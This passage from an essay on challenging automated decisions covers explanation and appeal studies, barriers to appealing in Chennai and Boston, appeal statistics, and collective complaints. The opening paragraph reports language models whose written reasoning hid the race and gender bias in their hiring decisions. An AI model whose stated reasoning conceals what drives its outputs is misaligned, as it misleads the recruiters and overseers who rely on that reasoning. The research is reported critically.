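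Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks studied hiring more directly in the same year. They gave several language models realistic details about the employer and CVs that differed in the candidate's apparent race or gender. Interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, generally in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of this, so a recruiter who checked only that reasoning would not have noticed the bias.

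Lenders can also use a language model just to turn SHAP or LIME figures into sentences. Pratama and Tseng gave a small model the four most important factors in a credit assessment and told it to explain how they affected the risk. In one case they audited, it described three factors as raising the risk when the figures showed that they lowered it. Current models would probably do better than this small one. But lenders can easily use software to check each sentence against the figures before sending the letter, and Pratama and Tseng conclude that careful prompting does not replace such a check.

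The employer could test whether a candidate's name affected the result by changing only the name and running the model many times with each version. Suppose the model accepts the CV in 60 of 100 runs with one name and 72 of 100 with another. That difference could still be due to chance, but chance would be a very unlikely explanation if the same rates held over 400 runs with each name. Ten queries per applicant might be ample for testing a scorecard, but an applicant limited to ten could learn almost nothing about this model.

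## What happens when people try to challenge a decision

Even if the nurse's bank has kept the input, the model and the 18%, an appeal reviewer will look at them only if she objects. She may not, because she first has to suspect a mistake, think an objection could succeed, and find the time to make one.

### How people judge explanations and appeals

One way to study this is to describe a refusal, vary how it came about, and ask people how fair it seems. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, did this online with 267 people. Everyone read about Kim, whose loan application a bank had rejected within a few hours. Kim wanted a house in some versions and a holiday in others. The researchers also varied three features of the process separately:

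- **Explanation.** Some participants saw only what information Kim had given the bank. Others also saw how much each item counted and which changes would have led to approval.
- **Human oversight.** Either the process was fully automated, or a bank employee checked decisions when the model's confidence was low.
- **Appeal.** Kim had no appeal, could object and add information for the same process to reassess, or could ask a different person for a new decision based on the original information.

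Explanations made participants rate the information Kim received as fairer, and both kinds of appeal made them rate the procedure as fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect on how fair they rated the procedure. In a Bayesian test, the ratings were about seven times as likely if oversight made no difference as if it did.

The employee in this story checked only low-confidence cases. An earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues had a person supervise every decision and also found no evidence of an effect, so people might not think more of an officer who read every file. Still, 75 of Yurrita's 267 participants asked for more human involvement when invited to comment. They may want a person they can talk to rather than an employee they never meet.

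Participants felt that Kim had little say even with an appeal. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's voice in the process at −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with a reassessment and −0.65 with a new decision-maker. Their ratings of Kim's influence over the outcome also stayed below zero.

Participants rated the two appeals, a reassessment and a review by a new decision-maker, as about equally fair, although the appeals correct different mistakes. Applicant A's record showed a missed payment that never happened. A could correct this in a reassessment, but a new decision-maker would see the same false entry. Applicant C, who missed a payment while in hospital, might gain nothing from either appeal. The reassessment could send the hospital record back to a model that has no input for it, and the new decision-maker would never see it. People can evidently consider an appeal fair even if it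 could not correct the mistake in their own case.

Yurrita and colleagues based the two appeals partly on work by Lyons and colleagues comparing appeal processes. According to *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2024), that work found that people want human review because it offers more room for dialogue and influence than review by an algorithm. A new decision based on the old file offers little room for either. In another experiment, by Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues, none of the appeal designs made people think the process was fairer, so the benefit may depend heavily on the setting.

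In a preliminary study, Yurrita and colleagues asked 58 people what they would want to challenge about a refused home loan. Twenty-eight mentioned the factors behind the decision or their weights, and ten objected to the use of AI. The most popular explanation, which 43% preferred overall, combined the weights with counterfactuals.

Nobody in these studies of Kim's loan lost money or filed an appeal. The results show what makes a process look fair to an onlooker, but a person who has just lost a house may see it differently.

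### Whether fewer appeals are a good sign

In a newer experiment, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine an unfavourable court decision made with the help of AI and say whether they would appeal, according to *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource. One group received no explanation, one learned how the AI worked, and one learned how it had reached its recommendation.

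The average intention to appeal was 5.26 on a seven-point scale without an explanation, 4.46 with the general explanation and 4.33 with the specific one. Confidence in the reliability of the process rose from 2.82 to 4.22.

The researchers present the increase in trust as good for the courts' legitimacy. Fewer appeals could indeed mean that people understood why they had lost and dropped hopeless cases. They could also mean that people trusted a decision they should have challenged. Suppose a court makes 100 unfavourable decisions, of which 20 are wrong:

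| Situation | Appeals against wrong decisions | Appeals against right decisions | All appeals | Wrong decisions nobody appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 10 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| The explanation helps people judge the decision | 18 | 22 | 40 | 2 |
| The explanation only reassures people | 8 | 32 | 40 | 12 |

Both explanations reduce appeals from 50 to 40, but the first leaves 2 mistakes unchallenged and the second leaves 12. Researchers who measure only the average intention to appeal can't tell the two apart. To do so, they would have to give some participants a decision containing a mistake that the explanation reveals, and see whether those participants become more likely to appeal.

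The Dublin results look to me more like an effect of reassurance. A general account of how an AI system works can't reveal a mistake in a person's case, yet it lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as the specific explanation did (0.93). Feeling respected also accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Courts should treat people with respect, but a courteous letter can make them feel respected even when the decision is wrong.

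In an exploratory analysis, Yurrita and colleagues similarly found that explanations improved ratings of the information most among participants who knew little about AI. These participants are probably also the least able to notice what an explanation leaves out.

This matters if a bank judges its explanations by how many complaints they prevent. A letter describing the bank's careful assessment process would probably produce fewer complaints than one mentioning the two phone bills, because it would give the nurse nothing specific to complain about.

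### What stops people from appealing

Karusala and colleagues interviewed 44 people about applications for land and housing in a mostly rural area near Chennai, India, and in two cities near Boston, United States. Twenty-six were applicants, and the rest included lawyers, case managers and officials. The decisions they studied did not involve algorithms. Some people scored by a model, such as the migrants whose cases the Home Office's tool sorts, face the same obstacles and also don't know that they were scored.

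Deadlines were a serious problem in the American cities, where applicants generally had ten days to answer a letter from the housing authority. Someone living in a homeless shelter may not check their post that often. One woman had asked about her application regularly for about a decade when she learned on a visit that the authority had removed her name from the list. Staff told her to reapply. A housing official said that few people answered letters offering them a chance to respond before being refused over a criminal record, and wondered whether they even received them.

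Long before any appeal, applicants in India lost wages while travelling to government offices and had to pay for copies of their documents. Officials sometimes claimed that an application had never arrived, and many asked for bribes. Staff from a local charity learned to keep a dated copy of each application and have an official sign it at every follow-up meeting.

Fear of reprisal discouraged people in India from challenging decisions. Residents of one village said a local leader had moved them down the list for government housing because they had not supported him in an election. Near Boston, people were reluctant more because they felt grateful and didn't want to cause trouble, especially if they were immigrants. A woman from El Salvador appealed successfully after the housing authority denied her priority status, but said she would not appeal again because she didn't want to bother anybody.

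Even after winning her appeal, she did not understand why the authority had turned her down, but her case manager did and guided her through the process. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins*, a summary of the research, concludes that an explanation was necessary but not sufficient for a challenge. In her case, the explanation only had to reach someone who could use it. A bank could make that easier by letting applicants name an adviser who receives a copy of every letter.

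Advisers also know which facts matter legally. One lawyer said that a tenant about to lose housing assistance might apologise and promise the problem wouldn't happen again. The lawyer would instead show that the tenant was being treated for anxiety and depression, and describe the changes that would prevent it. A counterfactual explanation of a model's output would not suggest that argument. Karusala and colleagues propose listing common defences alongside the explanation. For applicant C, a line inviting people to mention illness could be more useful than the exact weight of a missed payment.

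Yurrita and other researchers heard similar requests in 21 interviews with people who had rented out their homes. The interviewees wanted help understanding and contesting a decision, and to know who was responsible.

An organisation can also ask for missing information before it refuses anyone. Karusala and colleagues suggest that a system could do this when a case is close to the cut-off. The nurse, who scored 18% against a cut-off of 15%, might then be asked and could mention her promotion. But the people with the largest errors in their records would be the least likely to be asked. If a worse mistake had raised the nurse's score to 40%, the bank would have refused her without asking for more information.

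The interviews probably understate the obstacles. The researchers found many of the applicants through charities, lawyers and case managers, so people who gave up without finding help are likely to be missing.

### From records to proof

Anyone who does object needs records. The Indian charity's staff could use the country's freedom of information law to trace applications that officials had ignored. One worker said they knew which table an application was on, but few applicants could keep up that effort alone.

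Even people who ask for their records may get a useless answer, like the favourable score that Dun & Bradstreet Austria sent CK or the blacked-out files that Dutch parents received. These cases don't show how often organisations answer poorly, because someone who gets a complete answer has no reason to sue over it. Researchers could get a fairer estimate by sending the same request to randomly selected lenders and checking whether each reply includes the input, the original score and the cut-off.

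Even a complete reply may not be enough in court. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) distinguishes between getting information and turning it into evidence a court will accept. The nurse can do both fairly cheaply, because the phone company can confirm whose bills they were. A job applicant who suspects a model is biased has to test it and reproduce its behaviour, which takes money, access and an independent expert.

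In the cases that paper examines, such barriers often determined whether a claim could proceed, and many cases ended or settled before trial. A settlement may compensate the person who sued, but it usually leaves no ruling on whether the system was at fault, so the next applicant has to make the case from the beginning.

### What appeal figures can show

Even if half of all appeals succeed, the share of all refusals that were wrong could be much lower or higher. Suppose a health insurer refuses 1,000 claims, ten people appeal and five of them win. If the appeal decisions are right, five of those ten refusals were wrong and five were right. The appeals don't show how many of the other 990 were wrong, so the total number of wrong refusals could be anywhere from five to 995.

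People who appeal also probably differ from those who don't, and the success rate of appeals doesn't show whether the remaining refusals contain proportionally more mistakes or fewer. They may contain fewer if the people who appeal have unusually strong evidence. They could contain more if many people who don't appeal are like the woman from El Salvador, who had a winning case but needed a case manager's help to pursue it.

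Such figures are also not evidence about AI unless the insurer has recorded whether a model contributed to each refusal. Even then, a successful appeal does not necessarily mean the model made an error. A patient might win with a doctor's letter that neither the model nor the first reviewer had received, or the first reviewer might have ignored a correct output from the model.

To learn about the people who didn't appeal, the insurer has to check some of their cases. Suppose experienced staff review a random 100 of the 990 cases and find four mistakes. That suggests about 40 wrong refusals among the 990, compared with the five corrected on appeal. The sample is small, so the real number could plausibly be from about 10 to 100, but even 10 is twice the number corrected on appeal.

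Appeals also reveal mistakes in only one direction, because borrowers rarely complain about getting a loan they should have been refused. A bank that learned about its model's mistakes only from complaints could wrongly conclude that the model was too strict.

### Collective complaints and audits

People have to get through several stages to have a mistake corrected, and some drop out at each. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 100 applicants. Sixty suspect a mistake, 30 object in time, 15 get the records they need, and nine win. If better disclosure got the records to all 30 who objected, 18 would win at the same success rate, but 82 people would still have the wrong decision.

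These percentages are invented to illustrate a real difficulty. Disclosure is valuable to the people who use it, but the evidence from Chennai and Boston suggests that many others never use it. An organisation can't treat a low number of complaints as proof that its decisions are sound.

Acting together removes some of the obstacles. An organisation can pay for an expert whom individual applicants couldn't afford, and can keep going after individuals give up. Acting as a group may also protect people who are afraid to complain alone. In India, a group of women without death certificates for their missing husbands had applied repeatedly for widows' benefits. The district's most senior official gave them the necessary cards only after they went to the office together and attracted media attention.

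Groups can also find patterns. Suppose 200 refused borrowers compare their credit files and 12 find someone else's debts listed, in nine cases debts to the same phone company. The nurse alone would have seen what looked like a clerical error, but the group could show that the credit agency matches that company's customers by name without checking their dates of birth. Correcting the matching rule would also help people who never complained.

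One lawyer near Boston was building a case in this way against an algorithm that landlords used to screen tenants. Housing charities helped find people the tool had rejected, and the lawyers helped those people with their refusals. The lawyers also tested which applications the tool would accept and how the landlords and the screening company responded to appeals. The individual cases supplied evidence against the system, and the applicants got help that didn't depend on the lawsuit succeeding.

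In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 disputes over AI, including lawsuits, complaints to regulators and protests. Organisations responded by denying responsibility or harm, defending the algorithm, restricting people's ability to contest it, avoiding scrutiny, or making limited concessions and delaying. Victories were often partial or reversible, so Pi and colleagues advise campaigners to keep pressing an organisation after it promises a change. They also recommend arguing about procedural rights rather than only about technical faults, as the Houston teachers did before their school district settled.

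These cases can't show how often collective challenges succeed, because they are well-documented and mostly prominent disputes. They have the same problem as appeal figures, since a campaign that failed quietly would probably not be included.

In one successful challenge, British students campaigned against an algorithm for grading A-levels, the exams that decide many university places, and forced its withdrawal. Students across the country received their results on the same day and could compare them. People who are refused loans get their letters on different days and have no obvious way to find one another, so they depend much more on an organisation to bring them together.

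EU law gives such organisations some help. Article 110 of the AI Act added the Act to the Representative Actions Directive, which lets approved bodies sue on behalf of consumers, as BEUC had argued for in 2022. This could help the nurse as a borrower, but someone refused a job or a benefit is not usually acting as a consumer. Data protection complaints can cover workers too, and those from the 171 French drivers led to the Dutch fine against Uber. Enforcement can still fail. Pi and colleagues note that Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, has not complied with GDPR fines and has no establishment or assets in the EU.

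Collective complaints still depend on somebody noticing a problem, whereas an auditor can select files at random, including those of people who never knew that a model had scored them. A random sample also lets the auditor estimate the error rate. The 200 borrowers' cases couldn't provide that estimate because people who suspected a mistake were more likely to join the complaint. But the borrowers could tell the auditor what to look for, and the auditor could then find out how many other files contain a stranger's phone bills.
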